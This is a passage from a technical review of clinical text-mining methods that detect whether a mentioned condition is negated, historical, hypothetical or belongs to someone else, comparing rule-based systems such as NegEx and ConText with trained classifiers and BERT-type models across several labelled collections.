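The low scores for historical and hypothetical conditions come partly from the program's errors and partly from the human labels. ContextD found none of the 17 hypothetical conditions in the general practitioners' entries. But the two annotators often disagreed about which conditions were historical or hypothetical. One letter mentioned that the doctors had considered appendicitis and diverticulitis. One annotator labelled both diseases recent, because if the patient had them at all, they were current, and the other labelled them hypothetical. They also disagreed about "status na" ("status after"), which one of them consistently took to mean a past condition. When Afzal and colleagues examined 25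 conditions that ContextD had wrongly labelled historical, they traced eight of the errors to the human labels.

Other adaptations have done much better on past conditions. A French version, described in *SIFR annotator*, reached an F1 of about 0.9 on death certificates and hospital notes. *Contextual property detection in Dutch diagnosis descriptions for uncertainty, laterality and temporality* reports a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.95 for a later Dutch program. That program read short diagnosis descriptions, which are probably less likely to recount events from several dates. The scores seem to depend at least as much on the text and the definition of a past condition as on the method.

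### Why past conditions are hard to recognise

The word "history" causes much of the difficulty. It covers years in "history of COPD" but perhaps a few days in "No history of nasal congestion", from another emergency report. In "No focal sensory or motor deficits on history", from the reports that Mowery and colleagues studied, "history" means the doctor's interview with the patient and doesn't indicate when anything happened.

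The phrase "history of" also doesn't show whether the illness is over. CodingIntel's *Nicoletti Notes July 2026* (2026), a newsletter for coders, who turn medical notes into billing codes, traces the confusion to the phrase's older use for diseases patients had recovered from, such as measles or yellow fever. Physicians now use it for hypertension, diabetes and heart failure, which are mostly lifelong. If nothing else in the note makes clear that the condition is active, the coder has to leave it out or ask the physician.

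In line 3 of the invented note, "Takes furosemide" follows "History of CHF" and suggests that a doctor is still treating the heart failure. ConText cannot use this clue, because the scope of a cue ends with its sentence and the program has no information about what furosemide treats.

Definitions of "historical" differ, so the same label from two programs can have different meanings. ConText counts its 14-day limit from the date a condition began. clinlp, a Dutch toolkit that started from ConText, also uses two weeks but counts from the date the condition was last present. Its documentation gives long-standing blood pressure problems as an example of a current condition, which ConText's rule would make historical. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering on hospital records, defines the label as "Previously true, not necessarily current", which fits either reading.

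Chapman and colleagues set the limit at 14 days for surveillance, which has to separate a new cough that might belong to an outbreak from an old one, and they made the limit easy to change. No single limit suits every purpose. According to the clinlp documentation, everything before the admission might count as past in a discharge summary, even if the admission lasted months, while at a visit to a general practitioner an event from a few days ago might count as past. Physicians don't keep to a fixed limit either. The physician who labelled reports for Mowery and colleagues had the 14-day rule as a guideline but could overrule it.

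Even with an agreed limit, a program has to work out how long ago something happened. ConText recognised durations by patterns that contained a digit, so it missed "intermittent cough the last couple of weeks". It also labelled chest pressure historical because the patient had woken with it "at approximately 2:45", and its patterns did not cover times of day. It could not subtract dates, so it could not work out how long ago a "stroke in March 2000" had happened. ContextD had more elaborate patterns, but it misclassified a Dutch entry that recorded recent influenza and a plan in case the patient was no better within three weeks. It labelled the influenza as old because of the phrase about three weeks.

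Many conditions are mentioned without any words about time. For *Temporal Annotation of Clinical Text* (Mowery, Harkema and Chapman, 2008), three annotators reviewed the conditions in six types of report. They found a date, duration or similar expression attached to 21% of the conditions, and a cue such as "history" or "new" for 17%. A missing cue does no harm when the condition is recent, because the default label is correct, but a past condition without a cue gets the wrong label. One emergency report described a man who develops chest pain when he sits up in bed. The physician classed the pain as historical, although the sentence is in the present tense and has no cue. In the invented note, the program would record "Rash with penicillin at age 6" as a current rash, because "at age 6" matches none of ConText's cues for the past.

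In their 2009 study, Mowery and colleagues examined 854 conditions from 42 reports for other clues that a program might use. Section headings were among the most useful. Conditions under "Past Medical History", "Allergies" or "Social History" were usually historical, even when the entry was only "peanut allergy". Verb tense helped only in combination with other clues. Unexpectedly, "chronic" was associated with recent conditions, as in a note about treating chronic musculoskeletal pain with oxycodone, because doctors tend to use the word when a long-standing illness is the reason for the visit. "Status post" (after) indicated a past condition in pathology reports, but in a transfer diagnosis it could introduce the reason for the current admission.

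Physicians also use their knowledge of diseases. They assume that a patient who once had HIV or COPD still has it, and that a patient who once had influenza has recovered. Harkema and his co-authors concluded from the 2009 tests that telling historical from recent conditions requires knowledge beyond the surface clues that ConText picks up. Adding cues such as "pre-existing" and "in the past", which the first version lacked, would help, but a program would still need information about which diseases last.

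### What the errors did to the surveillance program

SySTR used ConText's labels to decide whether each condition in a report was acute, chronic or absent. It combined all the mentions of the condition, discarded those about other people and resolved contradictions. Chapman and colleagues checked these final decisions on 30 of the reports. SySTR made 51 errors, and ConText's mistakes caused 22 of them. Agreement with the physician was still high, with a kappa of 0.85.

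Chapman and colleagues attributed this to repetition in clinical reports. An emergency report may give a cough as the reason for the visit, describe it in the account of the illness and mention it again in the diagnosis. If ConText gets one mention wrong, SySTR can still reach the right answer from the others. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing conditions mentioned once in a report with those mentioned several times.

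They also wrote that how good the labels must be depends largely on the application. A program that watches for outbreaks counts many patients, so occasionally miscounting one changes the total very little. It also looks for common symptoms, which reports tend to repeat, whereas allergies and relatives' reactions to drugs may appear only once. In the invented note, only line 4 mentions facial swelling, so if a program attributed the swelling to the patient, no other line would correct the error.

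## Learning assertion status from labelled notes

Some of the clues that Mowery and colleagues found for past conditions, such as verb tense, helped only in combination with others. Nobody can write a rule for every useful combination. The alternative is to collect notes in which people have labelled each mention. A program called a classifier then calculates from these notes how much each clue should count.

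### How a classifier weighs clues

A developer first chooses the features, which are the facts about a mention that the classifier can use. Typical features are the words near the mention, any cue whose scope covers it, the heading of the section it appears in, and grammatical facts such as the nearest verb. Training then sets a weight for every combination of feature and status. To label a new mention, one common type, the maximum entropy classifier, adds up the weights for each status and turns the totals into probabilities:

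P(status) = e^(total for that status) / (sum of e^(total) over all statuses)

Training looks for the weights that make the human labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on very large weights.

Take line 4 of the invented note, "Mother had facial swelling on lisinopril", and an invented classifier with only two statuses.

| | Present | Someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 2.5 | 0 |
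| "Mother" before the mention | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Probability | 0.62 | 0.38 |

"Present" starts with a higher score because most mentions in the training notes are present. The weight for "mother" is too small to make up the difference, so the classifier labels the swelling as the patient's own. If the sentence stood under the heading "Family History", and that heading added 3.0 to the second column, the probability of "someone else's" would be 0.92. By contrast, ConText would act on "mother" however rare relatives' illnesses are, unless a termination term intervened.

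### The 2010 i2b2/VA task

Most work on learned assertion detection goes back to a 2010 competition run by i2b2, a US research centre for medical computing, with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to i2b2/VA's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010), the notes were discharge summaries from Partners HealthCare and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, both in Boston, and discharge summaries and progress notes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The organisers removed identifying details, and annotators labelled the notes by hand. Teams signed a data use agreement, had to stop development once they downloaded the test notes, and could submit up to three sets of results.

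Assertion status was the second of the task's three parts. Teams received notes with the medical problems already marked and had to give each problem one of six assertion statuses (all those listed earlier except "historical"). The scores therefore leave out any errors a program would make in finding the problems.

*Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) reports 349 training notes with 11,967 labelled problems and 477 test notes with 18,550. Almost 90% of the problems were labelled present or absent. The published percentages imply that the training notes contained only about 103 conditional mentions and 92 mentions of conditions in someone other than the patient, which are very few examples to learn from.

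### MITRE's entry

Clark and colleagues at MITRE built their entry from both rules and learned parts.

1. Patterns written by hand find the section headings and sort each section into a type, such as instructions or family history.
2. Two learned taggers mark cues for negation and uncertainty, and the scope of each cue. The team had trained them on radiology reports from the BioScope corpus.
3. Word lists pick out possible cues for the other statuses, such as "with exertion", "monitor for" and "mother". The team had no time to build scope finders for these.
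4. Rules combine the cues and scopes into a provisional status.
5. A maximum entropy classifier takes all of this as features, along with the words of the sentence, and assigns the final label.

In step 5, the rules no longer determine the final label on their own. A rule that is often wrong on the training notes gets a small weight, so a bad cue like "versus" in the first NegEx list should cause far fewer errors.

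The team added one kind of feature at a time and measured the overall F1 on the test notes to see what each kind contributed.

| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Other words in the sentence | 0.910 |
| + words of the mention itself | 0.925 |
| + type of section | 0.929 |
| + cue scopes around the mention | 0.930 |
| + word classes and clause boundaries | 0.934 |

The words alone accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The mention's own words helped because some terms, such as "nontender", almost always record an absence. Scope, the central problem for rule-based systems, added about 0.001, which could be chance (p = 0.19). Clark and colleagues suspected that their scope finder suited radiology reports better than these notes. The order in which the table adds features probably matters too, since scope adds less when the classifier already uses the "no" before a mention as a feature.

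Kim and colleagues made the same comparison by testing hand-written rules without word features. Their classifier scored 0.90 using only the output of ConText and the section heading, so rules and plain words performed about equally well alone. Both teams got better results by combining the two.

### Where the 1,219 errors fell

MITRE's scores varied widely between statuses.

| Status | Share of training mentions | Test mentions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
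|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 67.3% | 13,025 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Absent | 21.2% | 3,609 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Hypothetical | 5.4% | 717 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Someone else's | 0.8% | 145 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Possible | 4.5% | 883 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 0.9% | 171 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

A table in MITRE's paper overstates the number of present mentions, giving 18,550 out of a total of 24,075. The paper's confusion matrix, which compares the system's labels with the human ones, contains 18,550 mentions in total, of which 13,025 are present. The percentages in Kim and colleagues' paper agree with the matrix.

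| System's label | Truly present | Truly absent | Truly possible | Truly hypothetical | Truly conditional | Truly someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 12,762 | 264 | 383 | 75 | 112 | 24 |
| Absent | 121 | 3,321 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Possible | 101 | 19 | 470 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothetical | 31 | 3 | 11 | 616 | 6 | 0 |
| Conditional | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Someone else's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 113 |

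The correct labels lie on the diagonal and total 17,331, leaving the 1,219 errors. The top row, excluding its first cell, holds the 858 mentions that the system wrongly called present, which are the 70.4% of errors mentioned earlier. In another 263 errors, the system gave a different label to a mention that was present.

By these counts, the system mislabelled 2% of mentions of conditions the patient had, but it recorded 15.5% of mentions with any other status as present illnesses (858 of 5,525). ConText's developers chose its default status, whereas this system's default came from its training data, in which two-thirds of mentions were labelled present.

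Clark and colleagues found that their system labelled 264 absent conditions as present. In 156 of these, it gave a negation feature too little weight, and in the other 108 it found no negation cue. Missing cues were a more common reason for missing conditional mentions. In 63% of those misses, the relevant words, such as "with palpation", were on none of the team's lists.

Inconsistent human labels cause some of the errors. Kim and colleagues note that the guidelines class problems associated with allergies as conditional, so a system that fails on this status also misreads allergies. The annotators did not apply that rule consistently, so a classifier cannot learn the distinction reliably from their labels. MITRE's paper quotes two sentences of the same form, one about a patient allergic to sulfa and one about a patient allergic to penicillin and two other drugs. One is labelled conditional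 and the other present.

### What section headings contributed

Rarity alone does not explain which statuses the system handled poorly. Conditions attributed to someone other than the patient were the rarest, yet their F1 was 0.87, about twice that of conditional mentions. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the heading "Family History". 104 of the 113 mentions the system correctly assigned to someone else were in a section with that heading.

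The other nine were elsewhere in the notes, as were all 24 relatives' conditions that the system attributed to the patient by labelling them present. Outside family history sections, it therefore found nine and missed at least 24, a recall of at most 27%. One miss was "Her brother had developed the typical rash". In most of these cases, the system had detected the family word but given it too little weight. Line 4 of the invented note is this kind of sentence, with no heading above it.

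The system also relied on headings to identify hypothetical mentions. Of the 616 it got right, 224 were in instructions to the patient and 205 in medication sections, which include drugs to take as needed. It was less reliable when it had to judge from the wording. For example, it wrongly labelled the problems in "If problems with speech or weakness worsen", which was followed by advice to go to an emergency room, as hypothetical. The patient already has these problems, and only the worsening is hypothetical.

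A heading is good evidence as long as the note has one and the writer keeps to it. A program that receives only a single sentence or a passage from the middle of a note loses that evidence.

### High averages and rare statuses

The rarest statuses barely affect MITRE's micro average of 0.934, which compares with a macro average of about 0.78. The micro average would have risen only to 0.941 if the system had labelled every conditional mention correctly, and fallen only to about 0.926 if it had never used the labels "conditional" and "someone else's".

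i2b2 ranked the teams by micro average. Kim and colleagues came sixth of 21 with 0.930, although their system had found only 38 of the 171 conditional mentions, a recall of 22%. They considered the rare statuses too important to leave like that, and revised the system after the competition. The table sets both versions beside MITRE's entry and the winning one, by Berry de Bruijn and colleagues. The macro averages for those two are calculated from their published class scores.

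| System | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | F1, possible | F1, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.936 | 0.753 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| MITRE | 0.934 | 0.784 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Kim and colleagues, entry | 0.930 | 0.764 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Kim and colleagues, revised | 0.942 | 0.798 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The winner had the lowest macro average of the three entries, and a ranking by that measure would have put it last among them.

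The most effective change in the revised system was to use one classifier per status, each comparing that status with all the others, and pick the label with the highest confidence. The original system trained a separate classifier for every pair of statuses and let them vote, which tends to work badly when some classes are much rarer than others. Kim and colleagues checked each change by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the training notes and testing on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth was tested once. On its own, the new scheme raised recall for conditional mentions from 10% to 27% but lowered precision from 100% to 78%.

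They then removed 57 redundant training examples and added features aimed at particular statuses, including a question mark next to the mention, which doctors often use for a suspected disease, and a section heading about allergies. With all the changes, recall for conditional mentions in cross-validation reached 36%. On the test notes, the revised system found 52 of the 171 conditional mentions, 14 more than before, but still missed more than two thirds. It also wrongly labelled 12 mentions as conditional, up from 4.

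Nine years later, the scores had barely changed. *Improving Clinical Document Understanding on COVID-19 Research with Spark NLP* (2020) describes a biLSTM, a neural network that reads the words around a mention in both directions. The network scored 0.44 for conditional and 0.68 for possible, with a micro average of 0.939. Small differences between papers mean little because the data changed. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that the Pittsburgh notes are no longer in the collection, which leaves 12,592 problems in the test set.

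### Fine-tuned BERT-type models

BERT, which Google released in 2018, changed how developers build these classifiers. It is a neural network that is first trained to fill in hidden words in a very large body of unlabelled text. It thereby learns to represent each word by a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence, so "negative" gets different numbers in "gram negative" and "negative for pneumonia". A developer then fine-tunes the network by continuing its training on a much smaller set of labelled examples, without having to write cue lists or choose features.

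van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes*, fine-tuned six such models on the i2b2 notes. They fed in the whole sentence and put a marker on either side of the mention in question, so that a sentence with three diseases becomes three separate inputs. Two passes through the training data were enough.

| Model | F1, present | F1, absent | F1, possible |
|---|---|---|---|
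| Winning entry of 2010 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 0.643 |
| BERT, general text only | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.704 |
| BERT with further training on discharge summaries | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.786 |

The large improvement is in "possible", where two decades of cue lists had not helped much and the 2010 systems had all done poorly. Part of the improvement could come from an easier task, since van Aken and colleagues dropped the hypothetical, conditional and someone else's mentions and kept three classes. That effect seems small, because removing those three columns from MITRE's confusion matrix raises the F1 for "possible" only from 0.63 to about 0.64.

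The omission matters mainly because it leaves performance on the three dropped classes unmeasured. Those classes cover the mother's reaction to lisinopril and the fever that might develop, though they made up only 6% of the mentions and van Aken and colleagues thought the other three classes more important to doctors. Other researchers have merged the classes instead. *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) describes a system for finding symptoms of long COVID, whose developers fine-tuned BERT-type models on i2b2 data and 30 notes of their own, with one label for "present" and one for everything else. That is enough to count current symptoms, but the output doesn't distinguish a symptom the patient denied from one that a relative had.

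Van Aken and colleagues attributed about 45% of the best model's errors to inconsistent labels. Annotators had marked conditions described with phrases such as "concerning for" and "consistent with" sometimes as present and sometimes as possible. Another 20% of errors involved a cue some distance from the mention, as in a rash that "was examined further and is now resolved". Misspelt cues such as "probalbe" caused 5%. The model had evidently learned particular cue words from its training notes, so it shares this weakness with word lists.

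### Rules and BERT-type models on the same notes

van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023), in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, compared three methods on the Dutch records that Afzal and colleagues had labelled for ContextD. The methods were ContextD's rules, a biLSTM, and RobBERT, a Dutch relative of BERT. The test covered 12,419 medical terms, 1,748 of them negated, and used tenfold cross-validation, so the learned models had always trained on notes from the same collection. The table gives F1 for negated terms.

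| Type of note | Rules | biLSTM | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners' entries | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Specialists' letters | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Discharge letters | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Radiology reports | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The learned models outperformed the rules by a wider margin on notes that doctors had written more loosely. On radiology reports, which use stock phrases, the rules did as well as the biLSTM.

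Much of the difference comes from scope. The rules produced 331 wrong negations, 136 of them because they extended a cue's scope too far, and RobBERT had no errors of that kind. RobBERT also made 32 errors in which the cue negates some other word, as in "no further investigation of weight loss", compared with 119 for the rules. Neither word distance nor grammar rules could handle such sentences. RobBERT was less successful with the minus sign that Dutch doctors put after an absent symptom, and missed 23 such negations.

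RobBERT wrongly predicted negation 85 times and missed it 109 times. van Es and colleagues think the labelling scheme biases models towards "not negated", because "negated" requires explicit evidence and everything else, including doubtful cases, is labelled "not negated". A vote among the three methods did slightly worse than RobBERT alone, since the two weaker methods could outvote it. Even with an F1 of 0.94, close to the agreement between the human annotators, van Es and colleagues judged the methods unsuitable for decision support without a specialist's involvement.

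Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, tested ready-made systems on 984 reports from a US health system that had supplied no training data. Two medical students labelled 2,800 randomly chosen terms from the reports. medspaCy, a toolkit that implements ConText's rules, marked 884 terms as negated and was right about 315. CAN-BERT, a BERT-type model trained partly on the i2b2 data, marked 405 and was right about 311. Recall was therefore almost the same, at 0.80 for medspaCy and 0.79 for CAN-BERT, but precision was 0.36 for medspaCy and 0.77 for CAN-BERT.

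That comparison probably overstates CAN-BERT's advantage. Su and colleagues used the results on these same terms to choose the probability threshold above which CAN-BERT labels a term negated, and medspaCy has no such threshold to adjust. The rules' very low precision also needs explaining, because van Es and colleagues ran Dutch rules in medspaCy and got a precision of 0.90 on radiology reports. One possible reason is that the US annotators counted phrases like "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated, which a rule triggered by "no" would get wrong. Su and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the errors, so we can't tell how many this explains. But the choice of threshold can't account for all of the difference between medspaCy's 569 false negations and CAN-BERT's 94.

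### Replacing expert labels with a language model's

Labelling is the main expense in building all these classifiers. In a newer approach, distillation, a large language model labels the training notes and a small model learns from those labels. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, measured how much accuracy is lost this way. They used 6,000 English-language radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, where words such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax" trigger an alert. The task was to recognise when such a word describes neither a finding nor a suspicion, so that it triggers no alert.

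Weng and colleagues gave three language models, GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, ten examples each and had them label the training reports. They then trained 1,260 BERT-type models on between 42 and 4,200 reports each, using either human labels or a language model's, and tested them all on the same 1,200 reports.

| Training reports | Average F1 lead of human labels over distilled ones |
|---|---|
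| 42 to 840 | 0.042 |
| 1,260 to 4,200 | 0.022 |

Trained on all 4,200 reports with human labels, the three types of small model reached best F1 scores between 0.982 and 0.985. The choice of teacher model made no clear difference. GPT-5.3 Chat did better than Gemma and Qwen when labelling the test reports directly, with an F1 of 0.974, but the small models that learned from it were no better than the others.

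Weng and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 63 to 126 hours to label the 4,200 training reports. Using a language model instead took 6 to 12 hours of work on its instructions and about $77 in computing, which is cheaper at any realistic wage. Once trained, a small model processed the 1,200 test reports in under a minute for about one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80.

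The loss varied by type of negation. When BERT was trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels, its recall stayed at about 0.99 for ordinary negations such as "no evidence of" but dropped from 0.97 to 0.66 for shorthand such as "(–) metastasis". Other small models lost much less, and the average F1 would not have revealed BERT's problem. Weng and colleagues also examined 29 errors that one distilled model made but the same model trained on human labels did not. GPT-5.3 Chat had made 13 of the same errors.

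Labels from a language model might help most with the rare statuses, because the model could search thousands of notes for relatives' illnesses or drug reactions and supply far more than the hundred or so examples of each in the i2b2 training set. Weng and colleagues, whose scheme has only two labels, did not test this. Even within that scheme, the rare patterns were too scarce to measure. The test reports contained nine alert words in the least common type of uncertain statement, and none where the negation is part of the word, as in "nontumoral".

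## Test collections and why high scores did not transfer

Almost all the high scores so far come from programs that their developers built and tested on notes from the same source. A hospital that installs such a program will run it on different notes, written by different doctors. In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) used four collections of labelled text to measure how much accuracy programs lose when the source changes. They concluded that it is easy to optimise a program for one collection but hard to build one that works on all of them, although many people in the field considered negation detection a solved problem.

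### What each collection counts as negated

| Collection | Text | What annotators marked | Test mentions | Share negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx Test Set | Hand-picked sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports of six types | Findings, symptoms and diseases | 2,371 | 20.7% |
| i2b2 | Hospital notes from Boston and Pittsburgh | Medical problems | 18,550 | 19.5% |
| SHARP | Mayo Clinic radiology reports on narrowed arteries; breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle | Diseases, symptoms, drugs, tests, procedures and body parts | 1,154 | 4.2% |
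| MiPACQ | Mayo Clinic notes on colon cancer, medical encyclopedia articles, and questions from physicians | The widest range, including drugs, procedures and body parts | 1,721 | 9.2% |

All four collections treat "no wheezing" as negated, but they differ on single words that express an absence, such as "afebrile" (without fever). The i2b2 annotators judged what the writer meant, so they marked "afebrile" as absent. The other three collections require a separate negation word, so they don't count it as negated. Such terms, including abbreviations like "NAD" for "no acute distress", account for 299 of the 3,609 absent conditions in the i2b2 test notes.

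The collections differ more in which text the annotators marked. In "her chest x-ray", SHARP has separate mentions for the body part "chest" and the procedure "chest x-ray", while the i2b2 rules treat the whole phrase as one mention, including "her". The NegEx Test Set treats the statement "Right ventricular function is normal" as one mention. These choices affect the negation scores. Under SHARP's rules, "no small bowel obstruction" contains mentions of an obstruction, which the patient does not have, and a small bowel, which the patient does have. NegEx would probably label both absent and so get the small bowel wrong.

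Linguists annotated BioScope, which supplied the radiology reports for MITRE's scope finder, and they marked cues and scopes instead of conditions. According to *The BioScope corpus*, they chose the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope. In "There is no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics", "no" could rule out any impairment or only a primary one, and the annotators marked the wider scope. BioScope contains biology articles and abstracts as well as 1,954 radiology reports, and the same word can have very different uses in biological and clinical text. "Or" expresses uncertainty in 98% of its occurrences in the radiology reports but in only 9% of those in the abstracts.

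### The same programs on four collections

Wu and colleagues left BioScope out of their tests because it has no marked conditions. They ran Yale's version of NegEx, with its rules unmodified, on the other four collections. They also trained a classifier on each collection in turn, using nearby words, cues and grammatical patterns, including DepNeg's. Every program received text in which mentions of conditions were already marked. The table gives F1 for negated mentions. Bold figures are for in-domain data, where the training and test text came from the same source and were labeled under the same guidelines.

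| Program | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules | 0.623 | 0.821 | 0.713 | 0.953 |
| Trained on SHARP | **0.935** | 0.807 | 0.612 | 0.873 |
| Trained on i2b2 | 0.747 | **0.936** | 0.719 | 0.954 |
| Trained on MiPACQ | 0.729 | 0.826 | **0.736** | 0.593 |
| Trained on NegEx Test Set | 0.586 | 0.811 | 0.706 | – |
| Trained on the three other collections | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.699 |

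People wrote the rules after reading particular notes, so the rules may not do equally well everywhere, even though they have no training data. The updated NegEx rules were developed on another 120 Pittsburgh reports of much the same types as those in the NegEx Test Set, so 0.953 is in effect an in-domain score too.

SHARP's test notes contain only 48 negated mentions. *Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2013), an earlier manuscript, gives precision and recall for each test, which are enough to calculate the counts.

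| Program, tested on SHARP | Negations found, of 48 | Wrong negations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SHARP | 43 | 1 |
| Trained on i2b2 | 34 | 9 |
| NegEx rules | 33 | 25 |
| Trained on MiPACQ | 31 | 6 |
| Trained on NegEx Test Set | 29 | 22 |

NegEx's low score on SHARP is partly due to this shortage of negations. It wrongly marked 25 of the 1,106 non-negated mentions as negated, or 2.3%. On i2b2 this rate was higher, about 3.4%, yet precision was 85%, compared with 57% on SHARP, because i2b2 has many more true negations relative to the errors. If a fifth of SHARP's mentions had been negations, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.77. However, the classifier trained on SHARP still scored 0.935 despite the same shortage.

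MiPACQ was hard even for the classifier trained on it, which scored only 0.736. Most other programs scored close enough to this that the differences could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the collection's mixture of notes, encyclopedia articles and questions.

More outside data did not reliably help either. Training on all three other collections gave the best outside result on SHARP and i2b2, but on the NegEx Test Set that combination scored 0.699, while i2b2 alone scored 0.954. A classifier trained only on MiPACQ, the largest collection, found just 208 of the 491 negations in the NegEx Test Set, although nearly everything it marked was right. This may be partly because only 7% of MiPACQ's training mentions are negated, which gives "not negated" a high starting weight. There must be other reasons too, because the figure for SHARP is about 9% and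 the classifier trained on SHARP did far better.

### Which explanations Wu and colleagues tested

They first tested whether the amount of training data mattered. They trained the classifier on random samples of the i2b2 notes, from 10% to 100%, and averaged five runs at each size. On i2b2's own test notes, the score was still rising slowly at 100%. On SHARP and MiPACQ, it levelled off at around 20%, or roughly 500 negated mentions, so the remaining labels helped almost only on i2b2.

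Another possible explanation was the length of the marked phrases, since the guidelines differ on it. Longer mentions were harder in every collection. One-word mentions were easy in i2b2 and considerably harder in the others, perhaps partly because of words like "afebrile". But similarity in length did not predict which classifier would do well. The classifier trained on the very long phrases of the NegEx Test Set did about as well as those trained on the short phrases of SHARP and MiPACQ.

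The type of mention did not explain the drop either. SHARP and MiPACQ both include body parts, drugs and procedures, but Wu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on either collection had no consistent advantage on these mentions over classifiers trained only on diseases and symptoms. The SHARP classifier did relatively badly on body parts and procedures, even though its training data included both.

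Finally, they ranked the clues by how strongly each was associated with negation. The top clues were much the same in all four collections and mostly involved the word "no", but the rankings differed greatly further down. "Denies" within the ten words before a mention ranked 13th in the combined training data but 1,195th in SHARP. The word is rare in radiology reports, and SHARP's breast cancer notes contained only one example, of a patient denying smoking. A classifier trained on SHARP would therefore have learned almost nothing about line 2 of the invented note, "Denies chest pain". This is the study's most concrete explanation, but it doesn't explain why MiPACQ was harder than SHARP.

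Each of these factors probably contributes to the loss, but Wu and colleagues concluded that none fully explains it. They also concluded that the most reliable remedy is to label notes from the place where the program will run, or to have an expert adapt the rules to those notes.

### Adapting a program to new notes

Labelling is expensive, so researchers have tried to get more from existing labels. Wu and colleagues tried a method that gives each clue one weight shared by all collections and another for each collection. "No" can then keep a high shared weight, while "denies" has a high weight only where doctors use it. With training notes from all four collections, this raised F1 on SHARP from 0.897 to 0.979, but with 48 negations that difference could be due to chance. The gain was statistically reliable only on i2b2, where it was small, from 0.926 to 0.939. The method also needs some labelled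 notes from the new source.

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection* (2017), Miller, Bethard and colleagues tested methods that need only unlabelled notes from the new source. In one, called bootstrapping, the program labels the new notes, adds its most confident labels to its training data, and trains again. Another, structural correspondence learning, starts from clues that are common in both old and new notes and finds which clues specific to one source tend to occur with them. If an unfamiliar phrase keeps appearing where "no" would also appear, the program can treat the phrase as similar to "no". They also tried increasing the penalty on large weights, so that the classifier would depend less on any clue peculiar to its training notes.

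The adaptation experiments used the same classifier as Wu and colleagues and four collections: i2b2, MiPACQ, and two from the SHARP project, called Seed and Stratified. Before any adaptation, the average F1 over the twelve pairings of different training and test collections was 0.71. The best adaptation methods raised it to 0.74. Training and testing on the same collection gave an average of 0.85, so adaptation recovered about a fifth of the loss.

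Much of that gain may have come simply from the heavier penalty. When the classifier had trained on i2b2, the penalty matched the best of the more elaborate methods to within 0.01. But when it had trained on MiPACQ, the same penalty lowered F1 on Seed from 0.73 to 0.59. No method was best for every pair of collections, and Miller and colleagues called the results "disappointingly low". A hospital without labelled notes has no way to tell which method to use.

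Even these adaptation methods assume that someone can bring the old and new notes together, which privacy rules often prevent. Laparra, Bethard and Miller (2020), in *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language*, argue that the most widely studied forms of adaptation don't account for what hospitals can share.

BERT-type models start with much broader knowledge of language, but they still need local data. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, found that both NegBio's rules and NegBERT, a BERT-type model, generalised too poorly to use without further training. In *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a BERT classifier recorded both symptoms in "no chest pain or dyspnea" as adverse events. That classifier was trained to find adverse events and had no separate training in negation, so its errors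 are weak evidence of the limits of BERT-type models.

### NegEx in pathology reports and in Swedish

NegEx has performed unevenly outside discharge summaries. On the ten types of Pittsburgh reports from July 2000, its precision was 97% under a generous definition of absence. In 2004 Mitchell, Becich and colleagues, in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Negation Tagger in a Pipeline-based System*, ran it almost unchanged on surgical pathology reports and compared its output with labels from a panel of pathologists. In the Final Diagnosis section, which they considered key, precision was 84% and recall 80%. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* (Skeppstedt, 2011) reports that precision in the same study fell to 19% in another section.

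Pathology may be difficult partly because a larger share of its negations depend on "not", the least reliable of the common cues. In Chapman and colleagues' Pittsburgh counts, "not" triggered 16% of the negations in surgical pathology reports but only 5% in emergency reports. That can't explain a precision as low as 19%, since even "not" was right more often than that and most negations had other cues.

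Skeppstedt translated NegEx's phrases into Swedish and tested them on the part of the record where doctors write their assessment. The table compares sentences that contained a negation cue, because the published English results report figures for those sentences separately.

| | English discharge summaries | Swedish assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 84.5% | 75.2% |
| Recall | 82.4% | 81.9% |

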